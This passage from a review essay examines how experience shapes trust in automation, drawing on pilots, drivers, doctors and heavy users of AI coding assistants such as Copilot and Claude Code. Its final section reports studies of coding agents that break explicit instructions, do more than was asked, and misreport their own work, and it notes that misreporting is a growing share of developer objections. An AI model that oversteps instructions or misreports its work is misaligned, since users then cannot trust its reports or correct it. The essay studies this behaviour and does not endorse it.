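In *Understanding Pilots’ Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe compared pilots whose experience varied much more. They asked 202 airline pilots to explain events in which properly working automation did something unexpected. Each pilot got three of the five events in the table, and 178 questionnaires were complete enough to use.

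| What the aircraft did | Pilots who gave only acceptable explanations |
|---|---|
| Overshot the radio beam leading to the runway after a sharp turn | 83% |
| Climbed past a newly set altitude | 49% |
| Flew straight on after take-off when the pilot had told it to turn | 48% |
| Failed to join the approach to a new runway | 29% |
| Missed the required altitudes on a programmed descent | 21% |

Most pilots could explain the overshoot because it also happens when someone flying by hand meets the beam at too sharp an angle. The last two events depend on how the computer stores and uses data that pilots can't easily see.

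The captains in the sample had flown an average of about 9,400 hours in automated aircraft, and the first officers about 2,100. Captains rated the flight management system as slightly more understandable than first officers did, but neither flying experience nor experience with automation was related to how well pilots explained the events. However, pilots who thought the system was more predictable tended to give better explanations, whatever their experience.

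A written explanation is a demanding test and may miss tacit knowledge. A captain who can't explain why the aircraft flew past an altitude may still recognize the signs early and take over in time. But a pilot who leaves the autothrottle connected when abandoning a low-speed take-off in the simulator also lacks practical knowledge, and tacit skill is unlikely to make up for that if the pilot has never had to do this before.

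### Too few surprises to learn from

An *automation surprise* is an event in which automation does something its users didn't expect, or fails to do something they did expect. According to *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998), surprises are most likely when a system acts without an immediate instruction, its users don't fully understand it, and it gives them little feedback about what it is doing. Flight crews usually discover the misunderstanding from the aircraft's movement rather than the displays, for instance when the plane flies past the point where it should have started to descend.

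These surprises could teach pilots a lot, but they don't happen often. In *Automation surprise*, De Boer and Hurts surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and found that the average pilot had about three a year. Fewer than 10% of the cases they reviewed put the aircraft into an undesired state. If those cases are typical, a pilot would average more than three years between surprises that serious.

Surprises from the automation are rare, which is good for safety but gives pilots little to learn from. At three surprises a year, spread over many modes and situations, a pilot could fly for a decade without seeing some of the system's stranger behaviour. The NASA researcher Kathy Abbott told the journalist David Learmount that most pilots learn to handle the automation on the job and need about a year of airline flying to become competent. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that they taught pilots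 a set of basic modes and left them to pick up the rest in service.

Skilled crews also hide the automation's weaknesses from themselves. Woods and Sarter describe how pilots and airlines develop workarounds, such as avoiding certain functions or passing on warnings about them, so that clumsy automation rarely does any harm. The crew and the automation together then have a good safety record, which a pilot could easily take as evidence about the automation alone.

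### Why people miss failures

A pilot who knows how the automation can fail still has to notice when it does. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people worse at noticing failures. People who had other work besides monitoring an automated system missed more of its failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, whether the system's reliability was constant or varied.

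So the people who missed failures were able to spot them, but they were attending to something else, and because the system's reliability never changed, they had little reason to look back at it. This matters for anyone who starts an AI assistant on a long job so they can work on another, since their attention is divided from the start.

A person who checks automation as much as the stakes and its reliability warrant will still miss some failures, so missing one doesn't prove that someone was complacent.

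*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, reports complacency in experts as well as novices and concludes that simple practice doesn't overcome it. This makes sense if the automation seldom fails during practice, because people then learn how to work with the system but also learn that watching it is a waste of time.

The finding that complacency affects experts doesn't settle how it affects heavy users of AI assistants, because people can be good at their jobs without knowing their tools well. An expert pilot may be new to a particular automated aid, and only pilots who have used the aid for years have had a chance to learn where it fails.

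### Drivers forget the limits they never meet

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a chosen speed and a set distance from the car in front. It can't handle every situation, so the driver has to know when to take over. Drivers get used to it quickly. In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (2015), 15 people who had never used the system drove with it ten times on real roads. Their trust stopped changing at around the fifth drive.

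Users' trust can be stable and still be too high or too low. In *Designer Driving*, Kazi and colleagues had 15 drivers use a simulated cruise control over ten days. It always worked for some drivers, worked half the time for others, and never worked for the rest. Trust rose over time among drivers with the reliable version, and reliability influenced trust overall, but drivers' trust didn't properly match how reliable their version was.

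*The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control* (Beggiato and Krems, 2013) describes another simulator experiment, in which drivers started with different information about the system. The 51 participants drove the same 56 km of motorway three times within six weeks. One group had read an accurate description of the system, including all its possible failures. Another had read an idealized description that left the failures out. The third had read about the real failures and some invented ones, which never happened.

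With experience, people came to understand the system in more similar ways, even when they had started with wrong or incomplete information. But *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes when interacting with in-vehicle automation*, a thesis on how drivers learn to use such systems, reports that drivers tended to forget limits they never encountered. What drivers had learned at the start also had a lasting influence on their trust and understanding.

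The drivers who had read about invented failures were better off once they forgot them. But a driver can't tell an invented limit from a real but rare one by driving. If a real limit comes up on average once in 500 drives, about two-thirds of drivers won't have met it after 200 drives, and their experience will be the same as if the limit didn't exist.

Drivers may stop keeping a warning like this in mind for two reasons. Someone who has read that the system may fail in heavy rain, and then drives through heavy rain ten times without trouble, has evidence that gives them some reason to worry less. Someone who never drives in heavy rain has no such evidence, but may still forget this useful information because nothing brings it to mind. A questionnaire that shows only that drivers no longer have the warning in mind doesn't show which of these happened.

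Drivers seem to stay more alert when they experience a system's limits. In 2024, 45 people in a driving simulator at the Technical University of Munich took the same 25-minute city commute five times, with a day or two between drives. Their car steered, accelerated and braked by itself, but they had to supervise it, and it warned them if they looked away from the road for too long. For 22 of them, the automation worked perfectly until near the end of the last drive. For the other 23, it reached a limit five times on every drive. Each time, the car prompted them to take over and switched the automation off four seconds later.

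Near the end of the fifth drive, the automation failed without warning in both groups. It did not respond to a 10 km/h speed limit sign and headed for a barrier across the lane.

| | No earlier limits (22 drivers) | Five limits per drive (23 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Stepped in only after passing the sign | 19 | 15 |
| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, or crashed | 8 | 4 |
| Crashed | 2 | 1 |

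Drivers who had experienced the automation's limits reacted significantly faster than those who had not. They had also trusted the automation less and had looked more often at the instrument display, which showed whether the automation was on. There were too few crashes to compare between the groups. The groups also took part in separate experiments several months apart, so they may have differed in other ways.

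Practice alone might explain the faster reactions. By the time of the failure, drivers in the second group had practised taking over more than 20 times, which could have made them quicker even if their expectations of the automation were no more accurate.

In an emergency, general trust in a system may matter less than knowing what it can't do. Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, tested 26 drivers, some of whom already used the system. When the cruise control failed, the users' understanding of how it worked influenced their reactions, but how much they trusted it had no detectable effect. With so few drivers, the study could have missed a modest effect of trust. Still, the result fits the distinction between trusting a system as a whole and trusting it with particular jobs.

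### Doctors, devices and advice

Doctors who use automated devices in the operating room have shown gaps in their knowledge similar to those of pilots. Sarter and Woods cite studies that also link these gaps to poor feedback from the devices. A doctor who can't easily see what a device is doing is unlikely to discover that she has misunderstood it.

Research on operating-room incidents also gave Woods and Sarter their idea of the "going sour" accident. It starts with a minor problem that the team could recover from. A series of miscommunications between the team and the automation then makes the problem steadily worse. Such accidents are rare, partly because experienced staff usually step in before harm occurs. Experience can therefore protect patients even when it hasn't taught doctors how their equipment really works.

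Other medical systems give advice and leave the action to the doctor. They carry a different risk, *automation bias*, which is the tendency to follow an automated aid despite other evidence against it. Suppose software marks suspicious areas on an X-ray. A radiologist makes an error of *omission* if she overlooks a tumour because the software didn't mark it, and an error of *commission* if she orders a biopsy of harmless tissue because the software marked it.

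According to Parasuraman and Manzey's review, automation bias affects both novices and experts, and training or instructions can't prevent it. It can also affect teams, so a second reader isn't a complete safeguard. Experts may still be less prone to it than novices. A radiologist with 20 years' practice can often form a firm opinion of an image before she looks at the software's marks, whereas a trainee may have to rely mostly on those marks. If so, the radiologist's knowledge of X-rays protects her even if she doesn't know where the software fails.

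### What carries over to AI assistants

Coding agents closely fit the conditions under which Woods and Sarter expect surprises. An agent takes many steps without a new instruction for each, and its users only partly understand it and may see little of what it did along the way. Heavy users can also do what pilots do and stick to requests that have worked before. A developer who does this may have an excellent record with her agent but learn almost nothing about what else it can and can't do.

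Users of AI assistants encounter errors much more often than pilots do, which should make learning easier. At one wrong output a day, as in the earlier example, a user gets more than 200 a year, compared with about three automation surprises a year for a pilot. Even if she notices only a tenth of them, she has several times as many chances to learn as the pilot. That advantage will shrink as assistants improve.

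A flight management system is much easier to learn than a language model. It has a limited set of functions, and each follows fixed rules that instructors can teach. The pilots Sarter and Woods observed in training had classes and simulator sessions, then a four-hour simulator test before they could finish. If those pilots still had gaps in their understanding, users of a language model probably have more, since they can ask it for almost anything and usually have no formal training in where it fails.

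Pilots also had fairly stable software, though the airline's aircraft were running three slightly different versions of the flight management software during Sarter and Woods's survey. Pilots had to enter some data differently depending on the version. Sarter and Woods collected 54 reports of the computer rejecting pilots' entries because of these differences, often when the pilots were short of time. Some of the mix-ups contributed to aircraft breaking their altitude restrictions. The computer did show an "Invalid Entry" message when pilots' old habits no longer worked, whereas a new version of a language model will usually accept the same request as before, even if it now gets the answer wrong.

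## What do heavy users say about their trust, and does it change with use?

Programmers have had AI coding assistants only since 2021, and the companies that make them have replaced the underlying models many times. Most of what researchers know about trust over those years comes from asking users, and the answers seem to conflict. Trust rose on average in a study that followed the same students for ten days, but fell between 2024 and 2025 in a large yearly survey of developers. In one-time surveys, the people who use assistants most also tend to trust them most.

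### The same people, asked more than once

*Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* surveyed 71 students in an advanced software engineering course. About half had never used GitHub Copilot, an assistant that works inside a programmer's code editor. The students rated six statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) before an 80-minute class about Copilot, right after it, and again after a ten-day project. For the project, each student used Copilot to add a feature to an existing program of about 23,500 lines.

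| Statement (paraphrased) | Before class | After class | After project |
|---|---|---|---|
| I trust what Copilot produces | 3.18 | 3.06 | 3.31 |
| Its work matches a very competent person's | 2.73 | 2.86 | 3.14 |
| I understand it well enough to predict what it will do | 2.59 | 3.58 | 3.83 |
| I believe its output even when I can't be sure it's right | 2.42 | 2.49 | 2.55 |
| I like to use it for my own tasks | 2.38 | 2.89 | 2.99 |
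| I trust Copilot overall | 2.96 | 3.08 | 3.15 |

The average score across the six statements rose from 2.71 to 3.16. Nearly half of that rise comes from the statement about predicting what Copilot will do, which is the closest of the six to a trust model. But most of the increase for that statement came during the class, when the students had seen demonstrations and done one small exercise but no substantial work with Copilot. During the project, only the score for the comparison with a competent person rose by a statistically significant amount.

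The averages also obscure differences between students. Asked directly whether their trust had changed since the start of the project, 28 students said it had risen, 26 said it had fallen and 17 said it had stayed the same. Students who reported a rise most often mentioned correct code, and those who reported a fall often mentioned incorrect code, although everyone had been building the same feature.

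Some of these students may have learned much the same thing but described it differently. One reported that Copilot designed the feature well but couldn't handle edge cases (unusual inputs). A student who learns this trusts Copilot more with one part of the job and less with another, so could truthfully say that their trust had gone either up or down. More than a third of all the students, including 29% of those whose trust had risen, said Copilot needed a competent programmer to do some of the work.

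In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) followed 95 professional engineers for six months, from October 2024 to April 2025. All of them used AI assistants, about 60% daily. The questionnaires had no trust scale, but engineers did rank their concerns. The share whose main concern was code quality fell from 44% to 36%, while the share most concerned about maintainability, or how easy the code would be to change later, rose from 3% to 19%.

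This is roughly consistent with people learning first about the failures that show up quickly, because an engineer may need months to discover that nobody can safely modify a piece of code. Vella and Blincoe also suggest that growing familiarity with AI-written code may explain the change.

The engineers' written comments differed on whether they had become more careful. One recalled being "a lot more cautious" six months earlier and checking more facts. Another was now spending more time asking whether the code was correct, secure and maintainable. Asked about their own productivity, 77% of the engineers gave the same rating both times, and nobody's rating turned negative.

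It's hard to tell which tools these engineers' opinions were about, though, because 82% of them changed their set of tools during the six months, and the average number per person rose from 1.9 to 2.9. An engineer who switched from a general chatbot to a specialized coding tool could come to trust "AI assistants" more without changing their mind about either product.

### Why the yearly surveys point the other way

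Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys developers every year. In 2025, 33% of respondents said they trusted the accuracy of AI output, down from 43% in 2024 (The Decoder, *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*). The share who actively distrusted it rose from 31% to 46% (Tech Brew, 2025). Over the same year, the share of developers using AI tools grew from 62% to 79%, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026).

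Each survey reaches different people, so the share who trust AI output can fall from one year to the next even if nobody changes their mind. Newcomers to AI tools could explain part of the drop from 43% in 2024 to 33% in 2025. Suppose these figures describe only people who use the tools. Of every 100 developers, 62 used them in 2024, and about 27 of those trusted the output. In 2025, 79 used them. If the original 62 kept their opinions and none of the 17 newcomers trusted the output, the share would be 27 out of 79, or 34%. But it's hard to believe that no newcomers trusted it. If a quarter of them did, the share would be 39%, and newcomers would account for only about 4 of the 10 points.

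Another possibility is that the developers who trust AI most have stopped visiting Stack Overflow. One of Vella and Blincoe's engineers described taking coding problems to ChatGPT instead. Our World in Data, which republishes the Stack Overflow survey's figures on AI use, notes that frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see the survey. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) drew 30,903 responses, down from about 49,000 in 2025. If the most trusting developers have left, measured trust will fall even if no one has changed their mind. This is only a guess, but the same problem would affect any survey that recruits through a site that AI is replacing.

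Developers may also be giving assistants harder work. Suppose a developer starts by handing over only easy tasks, and the assistant gets 95% of them right. A year later, a better model gets 99% of the easy tasks right, but half the tasks she gives it are now difficult, and it gets 75% of those right. Overall, she sees it get 87% right. If asked whether she trusts the accuracy of AI output, she may well give a lower answer than before, although she trusts the assistant at least as much with every kind of task. Developers' use of AI has changed this quickly. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), 37% of respondents to an April 2026 survey used AI agents at work every day, up from 14% in the 2025 survey.

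Surveys that compare light and heavy users at a single moment give the most favourable picture of heavy users' trust. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that 47% of weekly users, but only 38% of daily users, named lack of trust in the results as a barrier to learning with AI. In Ververs and colleagues' survey from August and September 2026, respondents who used agents more tended to trust them more (the correlation of 0.58 mentioned earlier). If use and trust both follow bell curves, then of any two respondents, the one who uses agents more would also be the more trusting only about 70% of the time.

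The correlation covers 65 people who didn't count as agent users and 171 who used agents at least monthly, so some of it comes from the difference between the two groups. Among the agent users, 36% agreed that they trust their AI tools more than themselves for many tasks, and 47% disagreed. Worry about becoming too reliant on the tools didn't change with use.

Ververs and colleagues interpret the pattern as respondents becoming less afraid and learning to trust their tools over time. A single survey can't establish that, because people who trusted agents from the start may have used them more, and people who lost trust may have stopped using them.

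Trust can appear to rise with use just because disappointed users quit. For example, 100 people might all start with trust of 3 on a five-point scale. After six months, 50 might have risen to 4 and 50 fallen to 2, leaving the average at 3. If 30 of the disappointed people then quit, the remaining 70 users would average 3.4, and the 30 who quit would average 2. A one-off survey would show that users trust the assistant much more than non-users do, and that experienced users trust it more than beginners do.

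Following the same people doesn't solve this problem if those who stop using the tools don't answer the second questionnaire. Vella and Blincoe began with 158 engineers and could match only 95 of them six months later. The two groups looked alike in experience, role and other background, but Vella and Blincoe warn that disillusioned engineers may have been less willing to answer more questions about AI. They say their main productivity result, that 84% felt more productive, applies only to people who kept using the tools. The students couldn't drop Copilot so easily because their project required it, which may be one reason almost as many of them lost trust as gained it.

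So the studies can all be right. Trust probably rises for many people who keep using AI assistants and falls for many others, some of whom quit, while surveys of all developers keep adding new users and new kinds of work. None of these studies has followed a large group, including those who quit, long enough to show how a typical heavy user's trust changes over several years.

### What users hand over and what they keep

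Users agree much more about which tasks to delegate than about how much they trust assistants in general. Anthropic's engineers and researchers mostly gave Claude work that was easy to verify, self-contained, boring, or not important enough for quality to matter much. On average, they said 44% of the work they did with Claude was tasks they wouldn't have enjoyed. They kept high-level design for themselves, along with decisions that depended on "taste" or knowledge of the organization.

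*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) found similar rules outside Anthropic. Between August and October 2025, the researchers watched 13 developers work with coding agents for 45 minutes each and surveyed 99 others. All the developers had at least three years of professional experience and had used an agent before, but daily use wasn't required. The researchers counted how many survey responses described each kind of task as suitable or unsuitable for agents.

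| Kind of task | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Small or simple tasks | 33 | 1 |
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
| Tedious or repetitive work | 26 | 0 |
| Writing tests | 19 | 2 |
| Debugging in general | 12 | 8 |
| High-level planning and design | 13 | 23 |
| Complex tasks | 3 | 16 |
| Fitting into existing or old code | 3 | 17 |
| Work that needs knowledge of the business or field | 2 | 15 |
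| High-stakes or privacy-sensitive work | 0 | 8 |

These numbers count opinions that people volunteered, so they aren't success rates. For example, only 8 of the 99 mentioned high-stakes work, and the views of the other 91 are unknown. Some of the disagreement is also about what counts as using an agent. Many who liked agents for planning used them to brainstorm or to challenge their own plans, while some who objected were thinking of an agent that makes the design decisions alone.

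The rules can reflect the time it takes to explain a task as well as where people expect an agent to fail. Suppose a developer could do a job by hand in an hour. Explaining it to an agent takes 5 minutes, checking the result takes 2, and there is a 30% chance that she'll have to do the whole job herself anyway. Delegating it takes 5 + 2 + 0.3 × 60 = 25 minutes on average, which saves her 35 minutes. If the job would take her only ten minutes and the other numbers stay the same, delegating it takes 5 + 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 10 minutes on average, so she saves no time. One Anthropic employee usually didn't bother with Claude for jobs that would take less than ten minutes.

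Unwritten context has the same effect. If the hour-long job depends on things she knows about her team's code but has never written down, and writing them down takes 30 minutes, delegating takes 50 minutes and hardly seems worth it. Another Anthropic employee called this the "cold start problem" and thought it was probably the biggest obstacle to using Claude. Someone who keeps such a task may still trust the agent to do it well once it has the information. The preference for handing over boring work is even weaker evidence of trust, since people want to be rid of boring work whoever does it.

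Developers also reported exceptions to the rules. One of the 13 developers Huang and colleagues observed had used agents to move a project to React, a common toolkit for building web pages. This was a large job involving existing code. He said it took three days instead of about two weeks, and he didn't think his team had found a single bug since. Huang and colleagues suspect it went well because React is so widely used and the old code gave the agents something to follow. If so, "no big tasks" is too broad a rule, like that of the player who overrides the AI on all small shapes when it fails only on small circles.

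The rules have changed as the models have improved. Anthropic's staff described the limit of what they would delegate as a "moving target". One compared this to using Google Maps, at first only on unfamiliar routes, then for the last mile of familiar ones, and eventually for the daily commute, taking whatever route it suggested.

Some of the limits that early adopters placed on agents in 2025 still held a year later. Ververs and colleagues used the blogs of four early adopters to work out how they divided work with agents in 2025, then asked respondents in 2026 who should do each of 19 activities. Among agent users, 86% said people should mostly or entirely make the final decision on whether a change is ready to ship, and 73% said the same about defining what counts as evidence that it works. In contrast, 84% would leave throwaway prototypes mainly or entirely to the agent. Respondents also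 favored sharing with the agent two jobs that the early adopters had kept for themselves: judging which information matters for a task, and splitting work into pieces that a person can review.

### Inside or outside one's own expertise?

Anthropic's staff disagreed about whether to use Claude for work they knew well. Some used it mostly for subjects on the edge of their expertise, where it saved them the most time. Others preferred to use it for familiar work, where they could tell whether the result was right. A security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a talented but inexperienced colleague might suggest, with a flaw that took experience to see.

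Both sides are partly right, because expertise reduces the time an assistant saves but makes its mistakes easier to catch. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 20% of tasks. On code she knows well, a developer would need 30 minutes to do a task herself, and she catches nine in ten of the agent's mistakes. On unfamiliar code, she would need three hours and catches four in ten. The agent can save her far more time on the unfamiliar code, but she will miss a mistake in 12% of tasks there, compared with 2% on the code she knows. She should probably accept that risk for a private prototype, but probably not for a payment system.

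Several Anthropic employees follow something like this rule, and use Claude outside their own field when they think the work is simple. But people are worst at judging how simple something is when they don't know the subject. One employee, who said they didn't know the version-control program Git or the Linux operating system very well, considered most of their infrastructure problems easy enough for Claude. That may be true, but they might not notice if Claude got one wrong.

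The developers Huang and colleagues observed used agents differently on familiar and unfamiliar tasks. Nine let an agent change code within their expertise, and they reviewed every change. Three who let an agent change code on unfamiliar tasks didn't necessarily read it, but watched what the agent decided to do and whether the program worked. A fourth developer on an unfamiliar task wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain how the existing program fitted together. This avoids some of the risk, although a wrong explanation can also mislead someone who is new to a program.

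### How far to believe these accounts

Anthropic's study of its own staff is one of the most detailed accounts of how heavy users decide what to delegate, but the staff were describing their employer's product to company researchers, which could have made them more positive. They also had early access to new tools, and many probably know more about language models than other programmers do. Anthropic acknowledges that its staff are in a privileged position. The interviews date from August 2025, when Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were the company's most capable models, and it has since replaced both.

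Huang and colleagues avoided the problem of sampling from a single employer, but they found their 99 survey respondents through AI-related projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and deliberately looked for enthusiasts. About 6% of the people they wrote to replied.

In other workplaces, people may have reasons to sound more cautious than they are. One engineer in Vella and Blincoe's study had less faith that colleagues who used AI heavily understood their own code. A developer who knows that colleagues think this way has a good reason to say she reads every line, even if she doesn't.

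The same answer can also mean different things to different people, or to the same person over time. More than half of the Anthropic staff surveyed said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work to Claude, although they used it in about 60% of their work. Anthropic points out that some may have taken "fully delegate" to mean no checking, and others to mean light oversight. Vella and Blincoe note that an engineer who found AI frustrating six months ago may now have a different idea of what counts as frustrating, and so could give the same rating to a different experience.

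People can report only the knowledge they can put into words. A developer could give sensible advice like "simple, self-contained and easy to check" after a week with an agent, or after reading about one. Of Huang and colleagues' 99 respondents, 36 mentioned taking up agents out of curiosity after hearing about them from colleagues or influencers, so the agreement between the two studies might reflect shared advice as well as shared experience. What a heavy user has learned about her own codebase, such as which files an agent always gets wrong, may never come up in an interview. People can also be wrong about the experience they do describe, like the open-source developers who thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

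### Do people need to trust an assistant to keep using it?

All the studies above assume that trust helps explain how people use assistants. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) question this in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*. From April to June 2025, they studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore who used chatbots for everything from work emails to grief. The main participants all used a chatbot daily, but the 51 appear to include some of their friends and relatives, who didn't have to be daily users. The main participants recorded short videos about three experiences with AI. Researchers then interviewed them for about two hours at home or at work, and they often looked through the participant's recent chats together.

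Participants talked most about a stronger sense of *agency*, which Beacock and colleagues define as the ability to take meaningful action to shape the world around them. For some this meant getting a task done, such as fixing a door. Others felt they could think more clearly, manage their emotions, get on better with people or deal with institutions. One father in Singapore used a chatbot to learn about autism so that he could judge whether his son's clinicians knew what they were doing.

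People who felt such gains seldom cut back after an error, even a serious one. Rhonda (a pseudonym), a business owner, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It told her several times that the work was nearly done, but ten hours before the meeting it failed to deliver. She made the presentation herself and kept using the chatbot because she felt it had done so much for her in other ways, including helping her leave a cult. Sal, an American medical student, got investment advice based on a made-up figure and noticed only after a long conversation. The error didn't make him more cautious, and he said his trust couldn't be broken "because I never had it in the first place."

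Beacock and colleagues conclude that the usual theories of trust in machines may not fully explain how people use chatbots. According to those theories, people need a certain level of reliability before they adopt a machine, and they trust it more as it proves reliable. The participants seemed instead to judge whether they themselves felt more capable with the chatbot than without it.

This is a good argument against treating continued use as a sign of trust, but people whose trust is accurate would also be expected to keep using a chatbot after errors. Suppose a chatbot saves 30 minutes six times out of ten and wastes 10 minutes the other four times. It saves 14 minutes per use on average. Someone who correctly expects it to fail 40% of the time should keep using it, and one more failure gives them no reason to stop. Teddy, a salesman in the study, reasoned similarly. He was willing to risk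 an error if it was unlikely and wouldn't do much harm.

Trust still matters when a user decides which answers to check. Rhonda could reasonably keep using her chatbot but stop believing its claims that a job is nearly finished. The study shows that she kept using it, but not whether she learned to doubt those claims. Sal's case is more worrying. He said he had never trusted the chatbot, yet he relied on a figure it gave him through a long conversation without checking it. If he really expected the chatbot to be unreliable, he had a strong reason to look the number up.

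The study may also understate how much errors matter. The researchers recruited people who already used chatbots every day, so anyone who had given up after a bad mistake couldn't be a main participant. Google, which makes the chatbot Gemini, funded the research and employs several of the researchers. Many of the benefits people described, such as confidence or a clearer head, don't depend on the chatbot getting its facts right, whereas most of the value of a database migration depends on it being correct.

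A less selective survey found stronger reactions to errors. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, asked 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about *hallucinations*, which are false but plausible statements by a language model. Only 36% were daily users. Among all those who used language models, 49% said hallucinations hadn't changed their trust, 20% said they had lost a little trust and 31% said they had lost a lot. At least two of those who had lost a lot probably lost it during the survey, when they saw an example of a hallucination for the first time.

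Some of these respondents used "trust" to mean something closer to reliance. One said, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but trusted it only 70–80% when the answer had to be correct. This person was probably describing how willing they were to use an answer without checking it. Beacock and colleagues' participants may have distinguished trust from reliance when they denied trusting chatbots they relied on every day.

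Beacock and colleagues also found that people's reactions to failures depended on their self-confidence. When ChatGPT got stuck, Teddy blamed the tool and switched to DeepSeek, which solved the problem at once. Lila, who had struggled with self-doubt for years, got stuck endlessly revising work emails with ChatGPT and then berated herself for wasting time. A user who blames herself for a failure won't count it against the assistant, so she learns less about where it goes wrong. Programmers can blame themselves too. About 15% of the students with the Copilot project said that Copilot's output depended on the quality of their prompts. They were probably right, but a user who always blames the prompt will keep trusting the assistant however often it fails.

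## Do experienced users check an assistant's work differently?

Experienced users of coding agents individually approve fewer of the agent's actions than beginners, and they interrupt it more often while it works. The evidence comes from logs, so it doesn't depend on what people remember or admit. It is much less clear whether experienced users also catch more of the agent's mistakes.

### What users of Claude Code do

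The main source is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, Claude Code by default asked for permission before each action, such as editing a file or running a command, but users could turn on full auto-approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

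Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. People with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. A *turn* begins when the user sends a message and ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.

Anthropic thinks the two changes are related. Beginners who approve each action can refuse a bad one, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let Claude run, watch, and step in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users still check Claude's work, but at a different point.

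The reasons for interruptions only partly support this. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In smaller shares, the user had enough help to carry on alone (7%), wanted to take the next step personally (7%) or had changed the requirements (5%). If this mix is the same at every level of experience, interruptions to supply context or corrections still rise with experience, from about 1.6% of turns for beginners to about 2.9% for experienced users. But the mix may differ, because a user who has stopped reading Claude's work will still interrupt it when it hangs.

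Claude also stopped on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it stopped more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reasons were to offer a choice between approaches (35%), to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%) and to clarify a vague request (13%). A user who has learned that Claude asks when it is unsure can reasonably watch it less closely, but Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be asking at the right moments.

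Logs from outside the company show fewer questions from Claude. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share them. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. The difference between the logs may be partly due to counting, because *SWE-chat* appears to count only questions that Claude asks through a special question tool, which would leave out any it asks in ordinary text.

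Anthropic also found that the cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, while the median turn stayed at around 45 seconds. The rise was smooth across model releases, whereas better models alone should have produced a jump at each release. Anthropic suggests that users were also trusting Claude more and giving it more ambitious work, and that the product was improving.

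This is weak evidence about trust. People may take weeks to discover what a new model can do, so even a sudden improvement could look gradual. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled, so their length seems to depend a good deal on who is using Claude Code and what for.

### Most corrections come after the agent has finished

Interruptions are only a small part of how people correct agents. In the SWE-chat logs, users objected to about 46% of the agent's responses after it had finished, roughly ten times as often as they interrupted it. If experienced users object halfway through a job instead of at the end, interruptions could nearly double without any increase in corrections, though stopping early would still save time.

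To find out, researchers would need to count both kinds of correction for the same users over time. *Principal Trait Analysis* (Ikram, Du and colleagues, 2026) used SWE-chat and a set of student conversations to look for traits in how people work with AI, and found no clear trend in those traits over time.

The evidence about what developers correct is better. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects, including 5,785 sessions from an early release of SWE-chat. They used a language model to find episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done, then ran a second pass to discard poorly supported ones, which left 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

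| What the developer objected to | All episodes | In a code editor | On the command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit instruction | 38% | 32% | 49% |
| Misreading what the developer wanted | 27% | 28% | 24% |
| Misreporting its own work | 23% | 20% | 27% |
| Writing faulty code | 18% | 23% | 8% |
| Misdiagnosing the project or problem | 12% | 13% | 9% |
| Doing more than the developer asked | 10% | 12% | 8% |
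| Running commands wrongly | 3% | 2% | 4% |

An episode can appear in more than one row. Developers objected about twice as often to the assistant breaking their instructions as to faulty code, but this may undercount faulty code because developers may fix small bugs without mentioning them in the conversation. The 203 developers surveyed in *From Delegation to Action Approval* gave similar reasons for stepping in: 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, and 34% said it was about to run a risky command.

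In about 90% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues found, the only damage was to the developer's time and trust. Only 9% of episodes included a record of how the problem ended. In 91% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 3% the agent corrected itself. The researchers counted a mistake only if a developer objected to it, so the 3% figure doesn't show how often agents catch their own mistakes overall.

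A low rate of objections can mean either good work or little checking. Tang and colleagues found about 13 objections per 100 user messages in code editors, but only 5 on the command line, where developers tend to hand over broader jobs. The overall rate fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Agents probably improved during that period, but developers may also have checked less closely. A growing share of the objections involved agents misreporting their work, which is a problem for anyone who reads the agent's report instead of checking the work itself.

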